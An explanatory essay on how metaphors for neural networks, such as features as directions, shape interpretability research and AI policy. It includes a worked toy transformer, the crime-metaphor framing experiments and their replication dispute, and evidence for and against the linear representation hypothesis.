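# How explanatory metaphors for neural networks steer research agendas and policy thinking

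## What is an explanatory metaphor, and what does a transformer literally compute?

An explanatory metaphor describes one thing in terms of another to explain how the first works. Physicists have called gas molecules billiard balls, and biologists have called the genome a blueprint. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. A training procedure adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. Engineers design the procedure and choose the examples, but nobody writes the numbers, and a person learns almost nothing from reading them. People therefore use many metaphors to explain neural networks, calling part of a network a memory, or the whole network a parrot or a black box.

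Some of these comparisons have shaped what researchers build, and some have reached courts and legislatures. Most concern language models, which are programs that continue a text, and most language models now share one design, the transformer. To judge a comparison, readers need a rough idea of how metaphors work and an account of the arithmetic a transformer performs.

### Source, target and the unchecked middle

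A metaphor describes one thing, which scholars call the target, in terms of something more familiar, which they call the source. Lakoff and Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* begins with argument as the target and war as the source. English speakers talk of attacking positions, defending claims and shooting down objections. People also borrow from war in how they argue, planning strategies and counting somebody as the winner. Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, in which the aim is a balanced and pleasing performance. People there would behave so differently that an outsider might not recognise it as arguing.

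Every metaphor also leaves things out. In *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, Lakoff and Johnson (1980) list English metaphors for ideas, including people, plants, products, food and money. Treating ideas as people highlights that they arise, develop and die, but obscures that they have a market price. The metaphors sometimes contradict one another, and Lakoff and Johnson think it takes many of them to cover one abstract concept because each "hides more than it highlights". If that is also true for neural networks, there may be no single right metaphor for them.

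The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave a more exact account in 1966, with scientific models in mind. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, in which someone compares the Earth with the moon and wonders whether people live there. Known similarities, such as both bodies being spherical, make up the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the moon's lack of an atmosphere, make up the negative analogy. Open questions, such as whether the moon has people, make up the neutral analogy. Hesse set three conditions for arguing from the source (here, the Earth) to an open question about the target (the moon). The two must have some observable similarities, the features on each side must be causally connected, and there must be no known difference in a feature that is essential to the source. The argument for people on the moon fails the third condition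 because the moon has no atmosphere.

Much of a metaphor's value to research lies in the neutral analogy, the properties of the source that may or may not carry over. In *Understanding Metaphors in the Life Sciences*, Reynolds (2022) explains that calling gas molecules little billiard balls leaves open which other properties of billiard balls they share, and researchers can investigate each one. The risk is that a listener may assume these properties carry over without checking. Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton (2022) give the example of "learning" in *Metaphors for Designers Working with AI*. Models do change their behaviour in response to data, but someone who hears that a voice assistant learns may expect it to pick up their own household's habits, when the process in fact draws on pooled data from many users. They prefer "fitting", a duller word that is closer to the procedure.

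### Illustration, hypothesis, built-in assumption

A metaphor for a neural network can be an illustration, a hypothesis or a built-in assumption. An illustration gives a newcomer a picture, as when Maxwell compared the molecules of a gas to a swarm of bees, and no result depends on it. The metaphor becomes a hypothesis once somebody says what observation would count against it. It becomes a built-in assumption once researchers build it into a definition or a tool, because their results will then be in the metaphor's terms whatever the network is doing.

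The linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent features as directions in space, can be treated as a claim to test or built into the definition of a feature. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a model represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a "geometric structure" among a model's internal numbers and leaves its exact form open. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another survey, defines features as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts". The first definition allows for the discovery that some features are not directions, while the second rules this out. A tool can build in the same assumption. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions, will return directions from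 any model it is run on.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists three assumptions that many researchers hold informally: networks encode variables as features, layers combine these features in circuits, and the circuits carry out algorithms a person could follow. It is less clear whether experience corrects such assumptions. Murray-Rust and colleagues quote the computer scientist Philip Agre, who describes a process in which "ideas are made into techniques", and practitioners try the techniques on problems and then revise the ideas. Gigerenzer and Sturm are warier, because they see a bias in psychology towards theories that match researchers' tools. Statistics and the digital computer were research tools in that field before they became theories of the mind.

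People can also understand the same word differently. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) point out that "hallucination" means an erroneous or fabricated output in its narrow technical sense and a vivid perceptual experience in its everyday sense. A specialist can benefit from the persuasive force of the everyday sense, then fall back on the technical one when challenged. They add that this can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

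### Three words through a very small transformer

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. We can work through the text "The sky is" by hand, using a small toy transformer with invented numbers. It leaves out two things that real models need, a way of marking word order and a rescaling of the numbers between steps, but its other steps are the same as in a real transformer.

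The program looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. The toy model's vectors have two numbers each, while a real model's have thousands. From then on, the program keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream.

An attention head then mixes information across positions. It multiplies each vector by three sets of fixed numbers to get a query, a key and a value. In the toy example, the query and the key are both the vector's first entry, and the value is its second. The prediction uses only the output at the last position, "is", whose query is 1. Multiplying that query by each key gives the scores 0, 2 and 1. A function called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive fractions that add up to one.

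| Token | Starting vector | Key | Value | Share of attention from "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| sky | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| is | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

The head's result is the average of the values, weighted by these shares, which is 0.09 × 1 + 0.67 × 3 + 0.24 × 0, or about 2.1. The program uses another set of fixed numbers to put this result in the second slot, giving (0, 2.1). It then adds this to the running vector at "is", which changes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.1).

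Then the MLP layer transforms each position separately. In the toy model, this layer has one unit, which adds the vector's two entries, subtracts 2, and replaces any negative result with zero. At "is", the unit gets 1 + 2.1 − 2 = 1.1 and adds that to the first entry, so the vector becomes (2.1, 2.1). Without replacing negatives with zero, or another nonlinear step, the MLP layer could only rescale and add.

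Finally, the program compares the last vector with a set of fixed numbers for each word in its vocabulary. The toy example has three candidate words. "Blue" has (1, 1) and scores 2.1 + 2.1 = 4.2, "clear" has (1, 0.5) and scores 3.15, and "late" has (1, 0) and scores 2.1. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 68, 24 and 8 per cent. To write a longer text, the program picks a word, appends it and runs again.

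A real model has many heads side by side in each layer and many layers one after another, but the bookkeeping stays the same. If h₀ is the starting vector and the model has L layers, the final vector is

h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L),

where each term is what that component added. Because the total is a plain sum, researchers can ask what any one component contributed to it, which, as Barez and colleagues note, is a large part of why transformers suit this sort of study. They also call the residual stream a "shared communication channel", and write that attention mostly routes information while MLP layers often retrieve facts. Channels, routing and retrieval do not appear in the equations. They are claims about what the sums achieve in a trained model, and they need evidence of their own.

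This calculation uses two kinds of number. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training fixed: the lookup table, the multipliers inside the head, the 2 that the MLP layer subtracts, and the pairs attached to "blue", "clear" and "late". The activations are the numbers the program computes for a particular text, such as 2.1. If we give the toy "The train is", with (2, −3) as the vector for "train", the weights stay the same, but the head's result is now about −1.9, the MLP unit gives zero, the last vector is (1, −1.9), and "late" leads with 65 per cent. Engineers call the shares in the table "attention weights", but they are activations, because the program computes them afresh for every text. Whether a model contains a book is a question about its weights, while whether it is thinking about the book right now is a question about its activations, and evidence about one is not automatically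 evidence about the other.

### What the experiments can show

Anyone with full access to a model can record all its activations and change any of them during a run. Nearly all the evidence about what goes on inside language models comes from doing one or the other.

Probing reads a model's activations without changing them. Researchers collect activations for many texts, label each text with some property, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. In the toy, a probe at the last position could tell sky sentences from train sentences without error, since the head's result is 2.1 in one case and −1.9 in the other. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the toy's vectors had a third entry that counted the letters in each word, and every later weight multiplied that entry by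 zero. A probe could recover word length perfectly, even though changing the entry would have no effect on the three probabilities.

Real networks behave like this too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy did not track how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. Neuroscientists had already found a similar pattern in the human visual system. They can decode the category of an object someone is looking at from broad parts of that system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object.

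Researchers find out what a model uses by intervening on it. The bluntest intervention is deletion, or ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or some neutral value. If the toy model's head is deleted, the last vector stays at (1, 0), the MLP layer adds nothing, and each of the three words gets a probability of one third. This shows that the head matters, but not what it does. The head only brings over a number from an earlier position, and other weights link that number to "blue", but an observer might conclude that the head stores the fact that skies are blue. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They want researchers to state the operation they believe a component performs, and to derive from it which other quantities should change under an intervention and which should not.

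Deletion can also understate a component's importance. When researchers delete attention heads in a real model, later components partly compensate, to a degree that varies by input, so a small effect does not prove that a head contributed nothing. Hu and colleagues compare this with work on zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit. Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so neither result alone establishes the region's normal function.

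Swapping activations between runs, known as activation patching, is more precise. Inserting the head's output from "The train is" into the run on "The sky is" makes the toy model give "late" 65 per cent, exactly as if it had received the train sentence. The difference between the two answers must therefore pass through that head, which deletion could not have shown. But the result depends on the pair of texts. If the inserted output had come from "The sea is", the swap would have changed almost nothing, because the vectors for "sea" and "sky" are close, and the head would have looked unimportant. Hu and colleagues report that patching results in real models vary with both how researchers alter the input and how they measure the effect.

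The last common intervention, steering, adds a chosen vector to the activations. Adding (0, −4) just after the toy's head turns 2.1 into −1.9, and the sky comes out late. The best-known real case is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review the evidence in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The feature was active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It was strongest only when the bridge was present, which was evidence against its being a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said that it was the bridge.

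Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is a causal lever which the model exploits in producing its output. The steering result is better evidence that the feature can change the output than that the model normally uses it, because steering sets the feature far above the values later layers normally receive. Measuring how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer about San Francisco would require deleting it or swapping its value within the normal range. Barez and colleagues describe a second gap in the case of refusal, when a model declines a request. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but the same model may contain other structures that also affect refusal, and a successful steering experiment would not reveal them.

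## What evidence is there that metaphors change what people think and decide?

Lakoff and Johnson relied largely on evidence from how people talk, but people may repeat a phrase without drawing any conclusion from it. To find out whether a metaphor changes decisions, researchers have to give similar groups different metaphors and compare their choices. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime.

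### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences, new jails) and reform (finding root causes, fixing the economy, improving schools). Enforcement made up 74 per cent of the answers from students who read the beast version and 56 per cent from those who read the virus version.

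The prediction came from a separate group of 28 people, who had imagined a literal beast or virus loose in a city. Those who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to trace its source and stop it spreading. The students appear to have applied these remedies to crime.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested how this happens in four online experiments. Changing a single word in the first sentence was enough to produce a gap, with 71 per cent of beast readers favouring enforcement against 54 per cent of virus readers. The effect depended on the word being used to describe crime. When people instead supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, the two groups gave almost identical answers. In another version, people chose which issue to investigate before advising the city, and 40 per cent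 of beast readers picked the police or the prisons, against 22 per cent of virus readers. That gap vanished when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an early metaphor affects how people read the rest, so that a phrase like "defense systems" means one thing after a beast and another after a virus. Few readers noticed any influence. In the first experiment, only 3 per cent named the metaphor as important to their answer, and most of the others cited the statistics.

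In politics, people usually choose between proposals that someone else has written, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave people a list of four or five policies. Of those who had read about crime described as a beast, 42 per cent put an enforcement policy first, compared with 31 per cent of those who had read about it as a virus. People who had forgotten the metaphor moments later were just as likely to choose in line with it as people who remembered it.

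### The replication dispute

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) questioned this design in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* No participants read a version without the beast or virus metaphor, so it was unclear whether one metaphor or both influenced them. Participants also hadn't given an opinion before reading. And the report was full of other metaphors, such as saying the city had "succumbed to" crime, which fit a beast and a virus equally well and might have contributed to the effect.

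Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, comparing descriptions of crime as a beast or a virus with a neutral version ("Crime is a problem"). Some versions left out the text's other metaphors. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement policies. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the experiments. The first three had about 250 people each, which gave them little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers made the fourth much larger. Among its 1,026 participants, the average number of enforcement policies in the top two was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version.

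Reading about crime did seem to change people's opinions. In the two experiments that asked for opinions beforehand, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever version people read. But some of that rise may come from a change in the question, which was about a country's top ten cities before reading and about one city with a crime wave afterwards.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the effect was there but had been hidden by the coding of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch and community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement because 35 raters in 2011 placed it at 59 on a scale from pure reform (0) to pure enforcement (100). In 2014, 242 new raters placed it at 37.

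The result depends on how that one option is classified. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled the comparable part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, for a total of 876 people. Neighbourhood watch was the first choice of 32 per cent of the virus readers and 20 per cent of the beast readers. If it counts as enforcement, more virus readers than beast readers chose enforcement, by 61 per cent to 54, the opposite of the original finding. If it counts as reform, more beast readers chose enforcement, by 34.0 per cent to 29.6. The new ratings are a good reason to recode, but a result that changes direction with the classification of one policy is weak evidence either way. The 4.4-point gap is also small. A plain comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in six.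 Thibodeau and Boroditsky got a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 with a regression that also included sex, age and party.

Their cleaner test left out the disputed policy and offered 521 people a choice between more street patrols and educational reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 per cent of those who read about crime as a beast and 53.4 per cent of those who read about it as a virus (p = 0.039).

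| Experiment | People compared | Beast readers choosing enforcement | Virus readers choosing enforcement | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases, free answers | 485 | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| 2011, one word, free answers | 253 | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| 2013, first choice from a list | 939 | 42% | 31% | 11 |
| 2014, Steen and colleagues' largest, first choice | 697 | 53% | 55% | −2 |
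| 2015, pooled and recoded (includes 350 of the 697 above) | 876 | 34% | 30% | 4 |
| 2015, patrols or education only | 521 | 61% | 53% | 8 |

On these numbers, changing one word shifts the choices of between zero and about eight in every hundred readers. The early papers reported much larger effects. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also wrote in 2011 that the metaphors divided people more than party politics did, but this has not held up. In the two-policy experiment of 2015, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, nearly three times the gap between the two metaphors. Neither side revisited the finding about what people choose to investigate, which is the closest to setting a research agenda and is based on 178 people.

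Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, report that researchers who pooled many earlier experiments found metaphors more persuasive than literal wording, but with effects that were "statistically small and heterogeneous". Some metaphors persuaded people, some did nothing and some backfired. Their own three experiments used a made-up newspaper article calling for the United Nations to intervene between two made-up countries. Different versions said that the whole region might be "trapped", "entangled" or just "involved" in war. Less familiar metaphors, such as "entangled", improved readers' opinion of the article, and through that their opinion of the policy. In the crime experiments, readers seem to have taken a remedy from the metaphor itself, whereas here a less familiar metaphor made the remedy proposed in the article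 more appealing.

### When the topic is AI

Steen and colleagues suggest one reason why crime may be a poor topic for testing metaphors. People already understand it and have opinions about it, so they may not need a metaphor to make sense of it. Most people have no such prior understanding of neural networks, so metaphors may matter more there. This is still a guess, because the main experiments on AI vary a whole message instead of a single metaphor.

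*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment run inside a nationally representative online survey. Participants who read a text presenting AI as social progress were more supportive of developing and funding AI, and less supportive of banning it, than those who read a text presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the texts. The experiment shows that framing can change opinions about AI, but readers could have been responding to whether the text was positive or negative rather than reasoning from the Pandora's box metaphor. A better test would compare two equally negative metaphors that suggest different remedies, such as a beast and a virus.

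In an experiment in late 2021, the researchers Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, randomly assigning each legislator one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message gave only some background on the think tank. The stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the control message, about as much as the expert information did.

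Engagement here meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. This measures attention, and a legislator who clicks on a story about an arrest may still vote either way. The stories were not metaphors, and framing made little difference even to attention, since messages about ethics did as well as messages about economics. The experiment's main lesson is that expert information has no special advantage in getting legislators interested in AI.

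In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the phrase "AI is like", in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They collected 11,790 usable answers and sorted most of them into 20 groups using clustering software. The largest groups were tools and brains, at about 10 per cent each, followed by search engines at 9 per cent, while only 57 people called AI a thief.

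They also scored each answer for how human-like, warm and competent it made AI sound. To score human-likeness, they had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher". Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent and average warmth rose by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent.

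Cheng and colleagues then measured how well these factors predicted trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Age, gender, race, the date and people's use of AI tools together explained 12 per cent of the variance in trust and 10 per cent of the variance in willingness to adopt. The 20 metaphor groups added 3 percentage points for trust and 2 for adoption, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence added another 6 and 5. Knowing whether somebody pictures AI as a tool, a genie or a thief therefore improves the prediction only a little, and all the factors together leave about four-fifths of the variance unexplained.

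These results also don't show that people's metaphors shaped their trust rather than the reverse. Participants chose their own metaphors and answered the questions about trust in the same survey. An illustrator who distrusts AI because a company trained it on their drawings may call it a thief for that reason. Cheng and colleagues rule out causal conclusions, and note that thinking up a metaphor may have affected the answers that followed. The warmth score probably also picks up some of the attitude it is supposed to explain, because people who like AI will tend to write something nice about it. It is a rough measure too, and rated the answer "Shoddy thief" as warm. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, cites the same regression as evidence of how trust "can be metaphorically manipulated". Showing that would require an experiment that assigns metaphors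 at random and measures trust afterwards.

### From a comparison to a policy

Even a perfect experiment on readers could not settle whether a metaphor shaped a particular law or research programme, because institutions take years to decide and usually have several reasons. Legal scholars have mostly relied on historical cases instead. Matthijs Maas collects many of them in *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) and distinguishes five stages at which metaphors can affect technology policy.

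Metaphors can affect a technology at three stages. The first is innovation. Calling electric vehicles "computers on wheels" may have helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its early electric car. The second is the study of the technology's effects, where a comparison can determine which scholars take part. Legal scholars, for example, found it easier to engage with software once people compared code to legal text. The third is regulation, where metaphors and other framings influence which problems reach the agenda. Campaigners who stressed gruesome injuries made more progress against blinding lasers and landmines than against "killer robots".

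The fourth stage is policymaking, when a comparison can make one remedy look natural. If AI is a product, product safety law seems to fit, although it may miss risks that arise while a company is developing a system. The fifth is the response of legislatures and courts, which often extend old rules to new cases by analogy. If a chatbot is like a search engine, its owner might share some of the protection that American law gives online platforms for content their users post, but if it counts as a creator of content, the owner might be liable for what it produces.

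Maas catalogues 55 analogies for AI. They cover what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an optimisation process, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a judge, a weapon) and what side-effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophic risk). He lists the policy questions that each one brings forward. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons raises questions about arms races and proliferation, while calling it an environmental pollutant raises questions about its energy use. The catalogue is good evidence that officials have a choice of comparisons, but much weaker evidence that the choice changes what they do, because most entries record what an analogy would imply rather than a decision somebody made because of it.

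One of his historical cases comes closer. For more than a decade the US military described the internet and related systems as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command and influenced how lawyers applied international law to cyber operations. He quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who observes that a different metaphor, the "Information Superhighway", implies nationally funded infrastructure under federal regulation. That sounds more like a job for a civilian agency. Still, armed forces that depend on computer networks have reason to defend them, whatever the networks are called. To attribute these changes to the metaphor, a historian would want documents in which officials argued that the military needed a new command because cyberspace was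 a new domain.

This suggests a standard of proof with two conditions. A metaphor steers a decision if the decision relies on the comparison and a rival comparison would have supported a different decision. A decision relies on a comparison when the argument for it is incomplete without the comparison. A judge who quotes a vivid phrase and then decides on other grounds has not relied on it. The second condition is needed because an argument can rely on a comparison even when every plausible alternative would have supported the same decision, in which case the choice of comparison made no difference to the outcome.

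The crime experiments test the second condition directly because they randomly assign people to read about crime as a beast or as a virus. Nobody can rerun a court case or a decade of research that way, so the evidence there has to come from the reasons people gave, the assumptions behind their laws and tools, and others who started with a different comparison and reached a different conclusion. A metaphor's popularity is not enough to show that it changed what people did. A count of papers that use the linear representation hypothesis, for instance, measures how far the idea has spread, but the researchers might have built the same tools without it.

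## Are a model's features directions in space?

The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent features as directions. It treats a model's activations at one layer as a position in ordinary space, where a person can walk north without moving east. If the comparison holds, a model might have one direction for text in French and another for text about dogs, and researchers could read or change either property without affecting the other.

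Few explanatory metaphors translate so directly into equations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is about what an activation vector consists of. If a text has features with strengths z₁, z₂, …, z_m, then its activation vector x is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where each a is a fixed vector, the same for every text. The second claim, linear accessibility, is about reading the features back. Each feature also has a probe vector b, and the dot product of b with x (multiply matching entries, then add the results) gives that feature's strength, up to a small error. Steering relies on the first claim: adding 2a₃ to x has the same effect as raising the strength of feature 3 by 2.

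One reason to expect models to represent features as directions is that attention heads and MLP layers both begin by taking dot products with the residual stream, so the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Elhage and colleagues made this argument in 2022, in the paper that popularised the hypothesis. The argument explains why directions would be convenient for a network, but training could still produce a different representation.

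### Three features in two dimensions

A vector with two entries has room for only two perpendicular directions. Superposition is the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. A small example shows the drawback of this overlap.

Suppose a model has to store three features, "dogs", "tax" and "snow", in two dimensions. It can space them evenly around a circle, with dogs at (1, 0), tax at (−0.5, 0.87) and snow at (−0.5, −0.87). Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. If we use the same vectors for reading, the reading for dogs is

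z_dogs − 0.5 z_tax − 0.5 z_snow.

The first term is the signal and the other two are interference.

| Features present (strength 1) | Activation | Reading for dogs | Reading for tax | Reading for snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| dogs and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the readings are exactly right once a later step replaces negative values with zero, as the MLP layer in the toy transformer did. When two are present, both are still detected, but at half strength. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

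Real models have far more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, positive or negative. If 20 other features are present, each at strength 1, their interference partly cancels and typically adds up to about 0.07, which is small compared with a signal of 1.

Garg and colleagues proved that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, even when every feature must be readable by a dot product. The number that can be present at once is much more limited. If texts contain twice as many active features, the layer needs roughly four times as many dimensions for dot products to read them, but only about twice as many with a more complicated method. These results show that such storage is possible, which answers the objection that a model has too few dimensions for all its concepts, but they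 don't show that any model stores its concepts this way.

### The strong, weak and causal versions

People often mean different things by the hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit Smith with separating two versions in 2024. In the strong version, models represent all their features as directions, so one clear counterexample would refute it. Hardly anyone disputes the weak version, in which models represent some features this way.

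A third version comes from Park and colleagues, who define a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". They ask whether the differences between all such pairs lie in one shared subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. They prove that these three properties go together if one measures angles using what they call the causal inner product. But the proof covers only the last layer, just before the model scores the possible next words. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has a good explanation for this.

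Researchers also disagree about what counts as linear. Some mean that a feature lies along a single line. Others also accept a small flat subspace, such as a plane, and would call a circle in that plane linear too. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". Much of the argument about circles depends on which definition is used.

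### Word arithmetic, Othello and steering

The idea that features are directions became popular through word vectors, which earlier and simpler programs learned from large amounts of text. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen", as if one direction led from male to female. GloVe, one set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on a test of such analogies but below 30 per cent on a larger test with a wider range of relations. The arithmetic worked for some relations, but less generally than the famous examples suggested.

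Language models show a similar unevenness. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which a simple linear formula could map a country to its capital inside a model but could not map a company to its chief executive, although the model had learned both kinds of fact. Later work found that the linear pattern tends to appear when the two names often occur together in the training data. If so, the model must store or compute the chief executives in some way other than as a direction, which is a problem for the strong version.

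An instructive case involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of moves, without showing it a board, and used linear probes to look for the state of each square. Probes for black and white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and probes at the fourth of the model's seven layers reached 99 per cent.

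The two labellings contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. But a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so working out its colour means checking whether ownership and turn match, and a linear probe cannot make that comparison. Someone who had tried only the black and white labels could have published the result as a counterexample to the hypothesis. The better labels are a success for the hypothesis, because it led researchers to a simpler description of what the model had learned. But they also show how easily a defender can blame any failure on a poor choice of feature.

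Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a direction for "unknown" in three language models and added it while the models answered trivia questions. On questions where a model had given a wrong answer that it rarely repeated when asked again, it became 18 to 44 percentage points more likely to say it did not know. Where the model was confidently wrong and kept repeating the same answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points.

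Other behaviours are even harder to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering worked on average but was unreliable for many behaviours, and earlier studies had found that it can push some answers the wrong way. It was more reliable when the examples used to build the vector all pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too crude to approximate how the model represents a behaviour. That is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if a behaviour were vaguely defined and its examples had little in common. Different prompt styles also produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which makes it doubtful that each behaviour has one true direction.

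Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tried to derive a prediction that could more easily prove false. If a model builds its activations from a fixed stock of basic, or atomic, features, a sparse autoencoder should find the most common features first and keep them as its dictionary of directions grows. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for a standard statistical method.

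This is better evidence than a list of directions that happen to make sense to people, because the theory could have failed. However, the test for a match was fairly loose, allowing an angle of up to about 45 degrees, far closer than chance in thousands of dimensions but well short of identical. Nearly a third of the directions did not persist.

### Circles, spirals and onions

The best-known evidence against the strong version comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months.

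Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, like breeds of dog. Otherwise, they call it irreducible. A circle is irreducible even though it can be described by a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, so they are not independent, and both are nonzero for most points on the circle.

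To test whether the models use these circles, the researchers asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers then took the activation at the token for the starting day, moved it to another day's place on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 day questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so a model can evidently represent the days in a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

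*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarises work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that three mid-sized models represent whole numbers along a helix, shaped like a coiled spring, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the period of 10 tracks the last digit. Swapping activations confirmed that the helix plays a part in addition and subtraction.

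Csordás and colleagues found concentric codes, like the layers of an onion, in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. In these codes, two vectors can point the same way but represent different things because one is longer. This departs further from the idea of features as directions than a circle does, since direction alone no longer identifies the feature. But the finding is weak evidence of how often transformers do the same, because they are a different kind of network.

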